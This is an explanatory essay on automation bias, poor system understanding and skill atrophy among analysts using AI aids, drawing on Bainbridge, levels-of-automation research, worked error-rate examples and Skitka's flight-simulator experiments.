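# Skill atrophy, automation bias and poor system understanding when people work with AI

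## The three failures and the work they threaten

Automation bias, poor system understanding and skill atrophy can each lead skilled people to do worse work when a machine helps them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Poor system understanding means not knowing what the system does, what data it uses, which mode it is in, or where it is likely to fail. Skill atrophy, or deskilling, is the decline of an ability through lack of practice.

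Much of the early research on these problems dealt with cockpits and industrial control rooms. The same problems can arise wherever a person works with an aid, meaning any automated or AI system that supplies information, a recommendation or a draft. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the present-day examples of doctors who consult diagnostic algorithms and a security analyst whose AI assistant summarises intelligence reports. Their work is high-stakes analysis, as are safety review and nuclear safeguards (the inspection and accounting that verify that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use). In all of this work, a person pieces together evidence about something she cannot observe directly, and others act on her judgement.

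### One missed report

In a hypothetical case, an analyst monitors a chemical plant abroad for her government, which wants to know whether the plant has switched from making fertiliser to making weapons. Each morning an AI tool condenses about forty new reports into one page. Today's summary leaves out a report from a port, where a clerk noted a delivery of equipment the plant had never bought before. The analyst writes, incorrectly, that nothing at the plant has changed.

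Automation bias could lead the analyst to write that sentence in a few minutes. She knows that the aid sometimes omits things, and she is able to read the originals, which are one click away. But she sees nothing alarming on the page and starts to write without opening them.

Poor system understanding might cause her to fail even if she works hard. Suppose the port report is a scan, and nobody has told her that the aid reads typed text but skips scanned images. She traces every sentence of the summary to its source and finds each one accurate. She does not think to look for a missing report, because she believes the aid has read the whole folder.

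Skill atrophy could cause her to miss the significance of the delivery even with the port report open on her screen. The aid has read the raw reports for her for two years. She would once have seen that a fertiliser plant has no use for such equipment, but now the delivery looks like ordinary trade to her, and she passes over it as the aid did.

The assessment reads the same in every version, so a supervisor who sees only the text cannot tell what went wrong, even though each failure needs a different remedy. A reminder to check the originals might well be enough for the analyst who skipped them. It would help the analyst who misjudged the aid's coverage only if she opened the whole folder, not just the sources the summary cites. It would not help the analyst who can no longer see what the report means.

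### Accepting errors, and refusing good advice

*Automation*, Skitka's report on her research for NASA, divides the errors that automation bias produces into two kinds. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when people follow an aid's directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary signs in that information. The missed port report is an omission error. If the summary had said that the plant had cancelled an order, when the original mentioned only a delay, and the analyst had copied the claim, she would have made a commission error. Omissions are probably harder to catch in written analysis, since a false statement gives a careful reader something to look up.

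Jovchevski and colleagues further divide automation bias into weak and strong forms, according to whether the person saw the contrary evidence. In the weak form, a person relies on the aid's cue, or on the absence of one, without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, she has seen that evidence and follows the aid anyway. The analyst who never opened the folder shows the weak form. If she had read the port report, noticed that it did not fit the summary, and dropped it for that reason, she would have shown the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as plausibly negligence, and the strong form as an excessive transfer of trust from the person to the machine.

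They also limit the term to cases where contrary evidence was within the person's reach, because otherwise there was nothing to neglect. They exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. An analyst who has ten minutes to read forty reports and forwards the summary instead has been given an impossible task, and calling her biased would misplace the blame.

Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an aid less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. The term describes how a person checks, so someone can be complacent for months without making an error if the aid makes none. Usage varies. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. The broader sense of automation bias, which covers both, suits written analysis better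 because a summary can misstate one report and omit another in the same paragraph.

The cause of automation bias is disputed. One account is that people use the aid's output as a shortcut to save mental effort. The rival account is that they overtrust the aid, believing it more capable than it is. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes both complacency and automation bias to overtrust. The remedy depends on the cause, because someone who takes shortcuts needs time and a reason to look further, whereas someone who overtrusts needs a more accurate understanding of the aid. If the overtrust account is even partly right, automation bias and poor system understanding overlap, and the clean separation in the invented case will be rarer in practice.

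The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an aid's advice when following it would have been better. Jovchevski and colleagues describe people who discount or override an algorithm after seeing it err, even where it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Suppose the analyst learns of the missed port report and loses faith in the aid. The next month the aid flags a real change in the plant's purchases, but she dismisses the flag as noise and again writes that nothing has changed.

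Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means not following it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have done better "disuse". A programme that only teaches people to distrust the aid will replace over-reliance with under-reliance, and it may look successful if nobody counts the good advice they rejected.

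### A wrong picture of the aid

Every user has a mental model of the aid, a picture of how it behaves that she uses to predict its output and its errors. This picture need not be technical. The analyst did not need to know how a language model works, but she did need to know that the aid skipped scans. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) say that users' misunderstanding of a system's capabilities or limitations contributes significantly to incidents of harm, and that a wider gap between perceived and actual capability can cause automation bias or make it worse.

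Modern AI is harder for the people who work with it to understand. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, contrasts older decision aids with systems that learn from data. The older aids might perform badly, but they performed the same way on every use. A learning system can do well on the material it was trained to handle and then do badly on data that differ only slightly.

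A user's understanding of a system can also go out of date even if the user does nothing. The committee describes concept drift, in which the relationship between a system's inputs and the correct outputs changes over time. Its example is a military system that learned to find targets from an older set of images and must now search in a new region. The committee wants developers to make the limits of such systems clear to users, and it observes that most research on explaining AI has served developers, with far less for users.

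### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on the control rooms of industrial process plants, gives the classic explanation of how automation erodes the skill it depends on. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what people would expect.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The machine does the routine work, which is predictable enough to specify, and the operator does whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator is left to monitor the automatic system and, when it is not working, to take over or call someone who can.

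Taking over a process requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge writes that after a long period of watching, "a formerly experienced operator" may have become an inexperienced one. When he takes over, he will struggle to tell whether an odd reading was caused by a fault in the plant or by his own clumsy correction.

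Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. They build up working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching without practice does little to replace this. Operators also need time to form a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in by an alarm has no such preparation.

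Operators usually have to take manual control when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but they have neither. Automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by taking away the easy parts.

People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Citing vigilance research, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Managers can require a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, so he cannot check its decisions in real time. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, even though the designer found his judgement inadequate. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which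 rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Strauch's 2017 tribute, which borrows her title *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the problems were still unresolved more than three decades later. Researchers now describe an operator in this position as "out of the loop". The National Academies attribute this to problems with monitoring, vigilance and trust, to systems that give poor feedback and lack transparency, and to people being less engaged when they have less to do.

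Bainbridge's argument about speed and manual control applies much less to desk work than to a control room. She allowed that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and an analyst who has a week is better placed than an operator who has seconds. The analyst can also open the original reports, whereas the operator could not follow the computer's calculations. But the argument about knowledge still holds. If the analyst learned to recognise a strange delivery by reading thousands of ordinary ones, an aid that reads the ordinary ones for her removes the practice she needs to recognise the strange one. Bainbridge raised a similar worry about computer displays, wondering how much an operator would learn about a process if the display presented it so well that he never had to think about it. She was speculating, but the same worry applies to a fluent one-page summary.

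### How fast each failure acts

Automation bias affects one decision at a time. An analyst who trusts an AI summary on Monday may read the original documents on Tuesday because the stakes look higher or she has more time.

A user can misunderstand an AI aid from the first hour of use and go on misunderstanding it until something corrects the error. Ordinary use may never do so, because an aid that skips scans will still deliver a plausible page every morning. One sentence from the supplier could correct the error within a day. A later software update may change what the aid can read, which would make a user's correct understanding wrong overnight.

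Atrophy builds over months or years. Bainbridge gives no rate, and the rate presumably depends on the skill and how much the person still practices it. The decline is hard to see while the aid is running, because the person and the aid produce the visible output together. It would show in unaided performance, which is how well the person does the task with the aid switched off.

The failure to acquire skill develops over an even longer period. A learner never gains an ability because the aid did the work that would have taught it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An organisation in that position may see no loss until its older staff retire.

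These failures reinforce one another. Jovchevski and colleagues describe long-term deskilling as a well-recognised effect of every form of automation bias, which makes sense because each skipped check is also missed practice. Deskilling also increases automation bias, because a person who can no longer read the raw material has less to check the aid's version against, and so more reason to accept it.

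### What sets analytic work apart

*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a well-defined answer that can be checked, and new, structured information can solve it. Where the enemy will attack is a puzzle for troops who can look for tanks and listen for radio traffic. A mystery, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years, stems from human behaviour or some other very complex phenomenon. An analyst may not be able to know the answer, but she may know which events to watch for and try to work out how they relate.

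Many real tasks combine a puzzle with a mystery. Whether the plant received the equipment is a puzzle, and the aid's error about it distorts her view of the mystery, which is what the government behind the plant intends. Diagnosis is usually closer to a puzzle, since a biopsy or the course of the illness often settles the question.

Ground truth, the correct answer used to score a judgement, therefore comes late in analytic work or not at all. Dstl adds that even after the event, people rarely know what would have happened had they chosen differently. It found controlled experiments less helpful than it had hoped, partly for this reason and partly because so few people are free to take part. The shortage of participants could affect any trial that involves analysts or officers. The lack of answers also makes Bainbridge's problem worse. Her operators learned from feedback, and under manual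 control a mistake would often show within seconds. An analyst may never learn in her whole career which mysteries she got right, so she could lose skill without any sign of it.

Dstl is sceptical of talk of bias. It argues that calling a judgement biased requires some idea of the right answer and of how anyone would know it. In its example, a sailor must find a secret beach from clues. After he lands somewhere, his boss tells him that he was wrong and should sleep more and wear better glasses, but still cannot tell him where the beach is.

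The objection is sound against any claim to measure over-reliance on an aid when the question is a mystery, since nobody can show that the aid was wrong. It is weaker against automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because their definition depends on whether contrary evidence was available and what the person did about it. A supervisor who doesn't know what the plant is for can still find out whether the analyst opened the port report.

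The evidence is also partial, and some of it may be deliberately false. Dstl warns that partial data can mislead and that people who produce data to meet targets may distort it. An adversary can also plant reports. The National Academies add that learning systems can themselves be deliberately attacked, so their users have to watch for that too. An aid that summarizes forty reports in the same even tone can hide which sources are reliable and which are doubtful, and judging that is much of an analyst's job.

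Finally, others act on what she writes. The minister or inspector reads the assessment but not the folder behind it, and the assessment seldom shows which sentences a machine first drafted. An error she misses reaches people who are worse placed to catch it. It may also return to her if the finished assessment is added to the material the aid summarises the next month.

### Why the way an aid arrives matters

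None of this makes the failures inevitable. Kahn and colleagues call automation bias challenging but tractable. They trace it to the user, the technical design and the organisation, and see each as a place to intervene. They also point out that organisations can use the same technology very differently, depending on their doctrine, training and procedures. The National Academies urge designers to study the setting before they build: who the users are, how people and machines divide the work, and what range of situations can arise.

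In the invented case, the organisation that installed the aid could have told the analyst about the scanned documents and given her time to open the folder. It could have left some of the raw reading to her. It could also have given the aid a different part of the work, and that choice comes before the others.

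## Deciding which parts of the work to give to the aid

Intelligence analysis, diagnosis and safety review each involve several kinds of work, and an organisation can automate some and leave the rest to people. The analyst who watches the fertiliser plant has an AI tool that does the morning reading. Her employer could instead have used the tool only to find and translate reports, or let it draft the whole assessment. Each choice exposes her to different errors and leaves her with a different amount of practice.

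### Stages and levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a widely used vocabulary for these choices in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which divides work into four stages. Gathering, which they call information acquisition, means collecting and sorting raw material. Analysing means working out what the material suggests, for example by combining reports or projecting a trend. Deciding means choosing among possible conclusions or courses of action, and acting means carrying out the choice.

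A designer can automate each stage to a different level. The scheme uses a ten-point scale for decisions. At level 1 the machine gives no help. It lists all the options at level 2, narrows the list at level 3 and recommends a single option at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless she vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 the machine acts without waiting for her. At level 7 it informs her afterwards, at level 8 it informs her only if she asks, and at level 9 it does so only if its own rules call for it. At level 10 it does not involve her at all.

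*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combines stage and level into one quantity, the degree of automation. It rises when a machine takes over a later stage of the work or a larger share of the same stage.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) divides the work slightly differently, into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. This division suits analysts because it separates thinking of an explanation from choosing between explanations. In one of the paper's ten combinations, the "rigid system", the computer generates the options and the person only selects. An analyst who picks the best of three explanations proposed by an AI tool is in roughly this position. She makes the final choice, but she can't choose the right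 explanation if the tool hasn't proposed it.

### An analyst's day

The table below applies the four stages to an analyst's daily tasks. Translation and summary each belong to two stages, because a translator has to decide what an ambiguous phrase means, and summarizing means leaving material out as well as combining it.

| Task | Stage | Lower level of automation | Higher level of automation | What the analyst may miss |
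|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Gathering | The aid ranks all the reports | The aid shows only its top results | A relevant report outside the results |
| Translation | Gathering and analysing | The translation appears beside the original | The translation replaces the original | A second possible meaning |
| Summary | Gathering and analysing | The aid highlights passages in the full text | The aid delivers one page | A dropped or altered fact |
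| Hypotheses | Analysing | The aid adds to a list she has written | The aid supplies the list | An explanation nobody listed |
| Draft judgement | Deciding | The aid sets out evidence for and against | The aid writes the conclusion | A conclusion the evidence does not support |
| Release | Acting | The aid formats the text for her to send | The aid sends it unless she objects | The last chance to correct it |

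A plan for intelligence work shows how far up this table an organisation might go. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) compared an analyst's traditional activities with those in an imagined "human–machine ecosystem". Traditionally, she sets up her own searches, filters the results, reads them and looks for patterns. In the imagined version, a recommender system learns from her searches and brings her material. She and the system create hypotheses together, she rates them, and the system looks for evidence for and against the leading ones. Once she selects a working hypothesis, the system drafts the report for her to review.

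The committee was describing a future system and didn't test the arrangement. Its plan leaves most of the deciding to the analyst but gives much of the gathering and analysing to the machine. J.C.R. Licklider, an early theorist of computing, had proposed a different division in 1960. According to Tong's *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he wanted people to set goals, form hypotheses, determine criteria and evaluate results, while computers did the routine preparatory work. The two plans differ mainly in who should produce the hypotheses.

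An aid used only in the early stages can still do serious damage. The aid that left the port report out of its summary only gathered and condensed information, and the analyst made every decision herself, but she worked from an incomplete folder. If the aid had instead given her all the reports with a poor conclusion, she could have read the reports and rejected the conclusion.

### What happens when the aid fails

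Much of the later research takes its terms from an experiment that Endsley and Kiris (1995) reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and then made it fail so that people had to make the navigation decisions themselves. People with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening, took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

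Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including lost vigilance and changes in the feedback people received, but thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Planning a route requires working out how its parts relate, and someone who approves a proposed route can skip that work. An analyst who reads a summary to approve it is in a similar position.

Kaber and Endsley tested their ten combinations of human and computer control on thirty university students. In a simulation, the students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. They received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for boxes that got through. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

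Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed at three random moments, and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked the student what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

The students dealt with the most boxes when they devised the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer came up with strategies together. It made no significant difference whether the person, the computer or both selected from the options. The most boxes got past the students under fully manual control, so some automation helped.

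*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) qualifies this finding with results from what appears to be the same experiment. Automating the execution of the task produced the best routine results, but it helped only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well.

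The poor result for joint strategy is only a weak reason for caution about the National Academies' plan for joint hypotheses, because students had little time to consider the computer's suggestions as the boxes closed in, while an analyst with a week can consider several. The trials also lasted only ten minutes, so they can't show what happens to a skill over months.

Onnasch and colleagues pooled data from 18 experiments and found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But situation awareness also fell, and people performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely where automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action.

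For an analyst, that boundary lies between a tool that organises the evidence and one that offers a verdict. The finding is a reason to be wary of automated draft judgements, but a tool that only organises evidence isn't necessarily safe. If it analyses badly, it can remove the evidence the analyst would need to notice the problem.

The trade-off is still influential. Johnson (2025) bases the design of industrial systems on it and uses intermediate levels of automation to reduce it. The evidence for it is less clear than this use suggests. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), found only a few systematic studies, with somewhat mixed results. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex process control, report that models of this kind have been of little use for predicting performance there. They want researchers to move from constrained,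 artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face.

Some aids may not help even with routine work. In 2015, a U.S. Air Force review of about four decades of research listed longer decision times among the problems of decision aids, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. The laboratory results are probably right about the direction of the trade-off, but an organisation would have to switch the aid off to find out how much its own analysts will lose.

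Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose work Tong reviews, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a tool can have a high degree of both. A modern digital camera, for example, automates light sensing and image stabilisation but gives the photographer fine control over the picture. Similarly, a search tool could scan a million documents while letting the analyst see and change its filters. She could not read that many herself, so this addresses the problem of hidden omissions better than lowering the level of automation would, but it won't give her practice at reading the documents.

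### Evidence from people working with AI

Older experiments mostly tested what happens when automation breaks down. Modern AI aids more often keep running and give a plausible wrong answer, so researchers have also compared how people, AI systems and the two together perform on the same task.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI when the AI was the stronger of the two.

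The comparison is demanding. Suppose an analyst classifies 70% of reports correctly alone, the AI classifies 90%, and the analyst with the AI classifies 85%. The analyst has improved by 15 percentage points, but the combination still counts as a loss because it did worse than the AI alone. An organisation that would never let the AI work alone may care more about the analyst's improvement.

Drafting an assessment involves both creating content and deciding, because the draft contains a judgement about what is happening at the plant. Evidence that AI helps people write well therefore doesn't show that it helps them judge well, and a polished draft can make it hard to tell good writing from good judgement.

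Tong's January 2026 review of the field still reported the same split between judgement tasks and content creation. But the experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before the present generation of language models. With a stronger model, people and AI together could still do worse than the AI alone, if people keep overruling it when it is right. A stronger model could also improve both results, and we can't tell from the older experiments which will happen.

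Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave business tasks to 758 consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4, an early large language model. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better answers. On a problem chosen to look similar but lie outside those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it.

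*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, cites this experiment as direct evidence that the structure of the collaboration determines whether AI helps. The experiment is better evidence about the choice of task, because the harm appeared when consultants used the tool on a task beyond its abilities and could not tell that it was. The 19-point figure applies to GPT-4 in 2023. Newer models may easily do tasks that GPT-4 could not, but their users would still have to find out where the limits are.

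An aid can handle some parts of a single job well and others poorly. Siddique collects studies of language models in hazard analysis, where engineers try to list everything that could go wrong with a system. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of the responses they examined. Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on hazard and operability studies, a method for finding dangerous deviations in process plants, and judged only 19% to 37% of the scenarios semantically valid. Collier and colleagues found that models did adequately at identifying hazards but struggled to quantify the risks. These studies scored different things, so they don't yield a common accuracy rate, but they suggest that an organisation should test the aid on each part of the job it plans to hand over.

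Siddique then models four ways to divide a safety analysis. In *serial dependency*, the AI produces an analysis and an engineer reviews it. In *independent analysis*, the AI and the engineers work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst combines them. In *tool augmentation*, people do all the safety reasoning while the AI handles formatting and cross-referencing. In *human-initiated exploration*, the engineer finishes her own analysis before asking the AI to look for gaps.

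How an engineer and an AI divide the work can affect whether the AI helps at all. As an invented example, suppose the engineer alone would find 70% of a robot's hazards and the AI would find 50%. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, they both miss 15% of the hazards (30% of 50%) and together find 85%. Now suppose she starts from the AI's list, and it narrows her thinking so much that she finds only 40% of the hazards it lacks. She then adds 20% to the list's 50%, for a total of 70%, the same as she would find alone.

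Siddique expects serial review to narrow the engineer's search in this way because the engineer thinks in the AI's categories, spends most of her effort verifying its entries and doubts any hazard it didn't list. In the model, verification takes an estimated 60% to 70% of her effort, but no experiment in the paper measured this. Siddique also claims that whether the same tool helps or harms depends entirely on how people use it, and not on how capable it is, but the arithmetic shows that capability matters too. If the AI had found 80% of the hazards, the engineer who started from its list would have done better even with her narrowed search.

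### A thousand reports

The number of errors that get through depends on both the aid's accuracy and the reviewer's diligence. Suppose an aid processes 1,000 reports and gets 50 of them (5%) wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks. If she checks everything, she catches 40 errors and misses 10.

If she checks a random 30% of the outputs, she will see about 15 of the 50 errors and catch 12, leaving 38. That is still fewer than the 80 errors left by an analyst who does the work alone with an error rate of 8%.

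Now suppose the plant takes on a new supplier, whose unfamiliar paperwork raises the aid's error rate to 20%.

| Errors left in 1,000 reports | Aid wrong on 5% | Aid wrong on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer checks everything | 10 | 40 |
| Reviewer checks 30% | 38 | 152 |
| Analyst works alone | 80 | 80 |

The reviewer who checks 30% used to leave fewer than half as many errors as the analyst working alone. She now leaves almost twice as many, though her habits and skill haven't changed. If she doesn't know that the material is unfamiliar to the aid, she has no reason to check more of it.

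The figures come from one formula. Let *e* be the aid's error rate, *c* the share of outputs that the reviewer checks and *k* the share of errors she catches when she looks. The errors left in 1,000 reports are then

1,000 × *e* × (1 − *c* × *k*).

If the reviewer checks 30% of the reports and catches 80% of the errors in them, the aid loses its advantage over the lone analyst once its error rate passes about 10.5%. When the aid is wrong on 20% of reports, the reviewer has to check at least 75% of them to do as well as the lone analyst. If her catch rate fell from 80% to 50% because she no longer practised reading raw reports, she would leave 100 errors in the unfamiliar material even after checking every report.

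The example assumes that the reviewer never overturns a correct output and that unfamiliar material doesn't affect the lone analyst. The second assumption favors the analyst, because a new supplier's paperwork could easily confuse a person too. If her own error rate also rose to 20%, she would leave 200 errors, and even the 30% check would leave fewer. The comparison therefore requires measuring both people and the aid on the difficult material.

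These figures also assume random checking, which an organisation can change. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 reports are unfamiliar, with an error rate of 20%, and the other 800 are familiar, with an error rate of 5%. Each group contains 40 errors. A reviewer who checks 300 reports at random leaves about 61 of the 80 errors uncorrected. If she checks all 200 unfamiliar reports and 100 of the others, she leaves 44 for the same amount of work. But she can only do this if she knows which reports the aid is more likely to get wrong.

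### If the aid is more accurate than the person

One objection to this checking is that a good enough aid makes it pointless. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives the objection some support, since when the AI was better than the people working with it, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. A reviewer who makes mistakes can also introduce more errors than they correct.

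Suppose the aid gets 0.5% of reports wrong, or five in 1,000. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 and catches 80% of the errors removes four. If she also wrongly overturns 2% of the correct reports, she introduces about 20 new errors, so the organisation ends up with about 21 errors instead of five. At these rates, her checking reduces errors only if the aid's error rate is above about 2.4%.

The objection holds for a stable task in which the organisation has measured the aid's accuracy and errors do little harm. Sorting incoming reports by language may well qualify. The languages change slowly, the organisation can estimate the error rate from a sample, and a reader who opens a misfiled report will see the mistake at once. Having a person confirm every label would waste time she could use to work on the reports.

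Measuring a very low error rate requires checking many outputs. If a reviewer checks 600 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. If she checks only 50 and finds none, the same level of confidence only rules out rates above nearly 6%. Both figures assume that she would recognise an error if she saw one, and applying them to future outputs assumes that those will resemble the sample.

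An average can also hide a total failure on one kind of material. Suppose scans make up 0.5% of the reports on the fertiliser plant, and the aid skips every scan but handles everything else perfectly. It is then 99.5% accurate but misses the port report, which is a scan. An adversary who learned about the gap could put whatever he wanted to hide into scans, and last year's average would not reflect that danger.

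Many safety judgements, like Dstl's mysteries, have no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. Siddique gives the example of a humanoid robot that moves its arm unexpectedly. The hazard is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not respond to a warning. Careful, experienced engineers can also produce different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident) for the same system. Nobody can verify before deployment that a list of hazards is complete. Anyone who claims that the AI is more accurate than the engineer at such work needs to explain what counted as correct.

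Even when the error rates are known, the consequences of each kind of error can change whether human review is worthwhile. In the earlier example, the aid makes five errors in 1,000 reports, and the reviewer catches four of them but wrongly overturns 20 correct outputs, so she adds more errors than she removes. But if each wrongly overturned output takes an hour of follow-up and each missed error takes 100 hours, her review adds 20 hours of work and saves 400. The difference is far larger if a missed error means that a government fails to notice a weapons programme.

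A human reviewer won't necessarily catch an error just because it is serious. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum" that echoes Bainbridge, in which overseers become less able to take over from a system as it becomes more reliable. A person who finds one error in 200 reports gets little practice at finding errors.

For the fertiliser plant, the more defensible division is to have the aid search, rank and translate everything, show the originals beside the translations, and list the files it could not read. The analyst would write her own hypotheses before asking the aid for others. She would also write the judgement, using the aid to look for evidence against it. This takes more time than working from a one-page summary and a finished draft. Whether it leaves fewer errors depends on how many originals she opens and how many mistakes she catches when she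 does, and her employer would have to measure both.

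## Testing whether people accept wrong output

To measure how often its analysts accept an automated aid's mistakes, an organisation has to show them deliberate mistakes and record how they respond. Waiting for real mistakes takes too long, and an error that everybody accepted leaves no record. Psychologists ran such tests with simulated flights in the 1990s, and medical researchers have since run them with doctors.

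### Why people stop checking

An aid gives people an answer before they have looked for the evidence they would otherwise need to reach one. To the analyst with a one-page summary of the day's forty reports on the fertiliser plant, opening the originals can feel like redoing a finished job, so she relies on the summary and turns to other work.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually considered separately, and built one model of both centred on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People neglect the task that seems to be running by itself. This could also explain how someone can glance at contrary evidence and fail to take it in.

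A run of correct outputs strengthens the habit of accepting them without checking. If 19 of every 20 summaries are right, an analyst who checks them all will usually find nothing wrong, and she may well conclude that checking wastes her time. If she stops checking, she probably won't notice any difference.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of Skitka's research, adds social explanations. People make less effort in a group than alone, and they may treat a computer as another member of the group. They feel less responsible for a task they share with it. They may also defer to it as an authority because they assume it is smarter than they are.

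### The flight experiments

The best-known test is an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulator, one at a time. According to Skitka, their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. Meanwhile, they had to watch four gauges and a map, and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

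Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid was not completely reliable, and told them that the gauges and map were always right. The students could therefore check the aid against other information on the same screen.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events, and on six of those it gave no message. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without an aid. Any response, right or wrong, counted as noticing the event, so the difference reflects vigilance and not knowledge of which button to press.

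On the other six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of the six on average, or 65%. Only one student followed none, while 23% followed all six. This rate can't be compared with an unaided one, because a person without an aid has no instruction to follow. The omission result is therefore better evidence that the aid caused the errors.

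The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. The aid was a net benefit if every event matters equally, but it could have done far more harm than good if the six lost responses included the one to the engine fire.

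The experiment also bears on the dispute over whether people take shortcuts or trust the aid too much. When asked afterwards, the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81% on average, although it had announced 94% of events. Since they believed the aid missed nearly one event in five, they should have watched the gauges, but they mostly didn't, which is hard to explain by overtrust alone.

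Trust seems to have made some difference, though. Students who estimated that the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. (Skitka's text states the opposite, but the negative correlations in the report are between errors and estimated failures.) Students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

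The results also fit poorly with a simple version of the attention account. The two groups showed no significant difference in tracking, although the students with the aid should have kept the symbol closer to its target if the aid had freed their attention for the joystick. They did not find the work any easier, either. They evidently stopped watching the gauges without putting the saved effort to any use the researchers could measure.

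A second experiment tested whether people make fewer errors when someone else is also monitoring. Skitka's team recruited 144 students. 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, in which both members were responsible for monitoring. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each. Having a partner made no significant difference to either. The co-pilot in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, so a second reader with nothing else to do might perform better. Still, an organisation that relies on a second reader should test the two people together before treating them as two separate checks.

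Some of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and some were told in training that they must verify. Neither measure had a significant effect. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, made fewer commission errors than those with ordinary training (2.59 vs. 3.84), but not fewer omission errors. This might be because a wrong instruction reminded students of the warning from training, and they had no such reminder when the aid failed to send a message.

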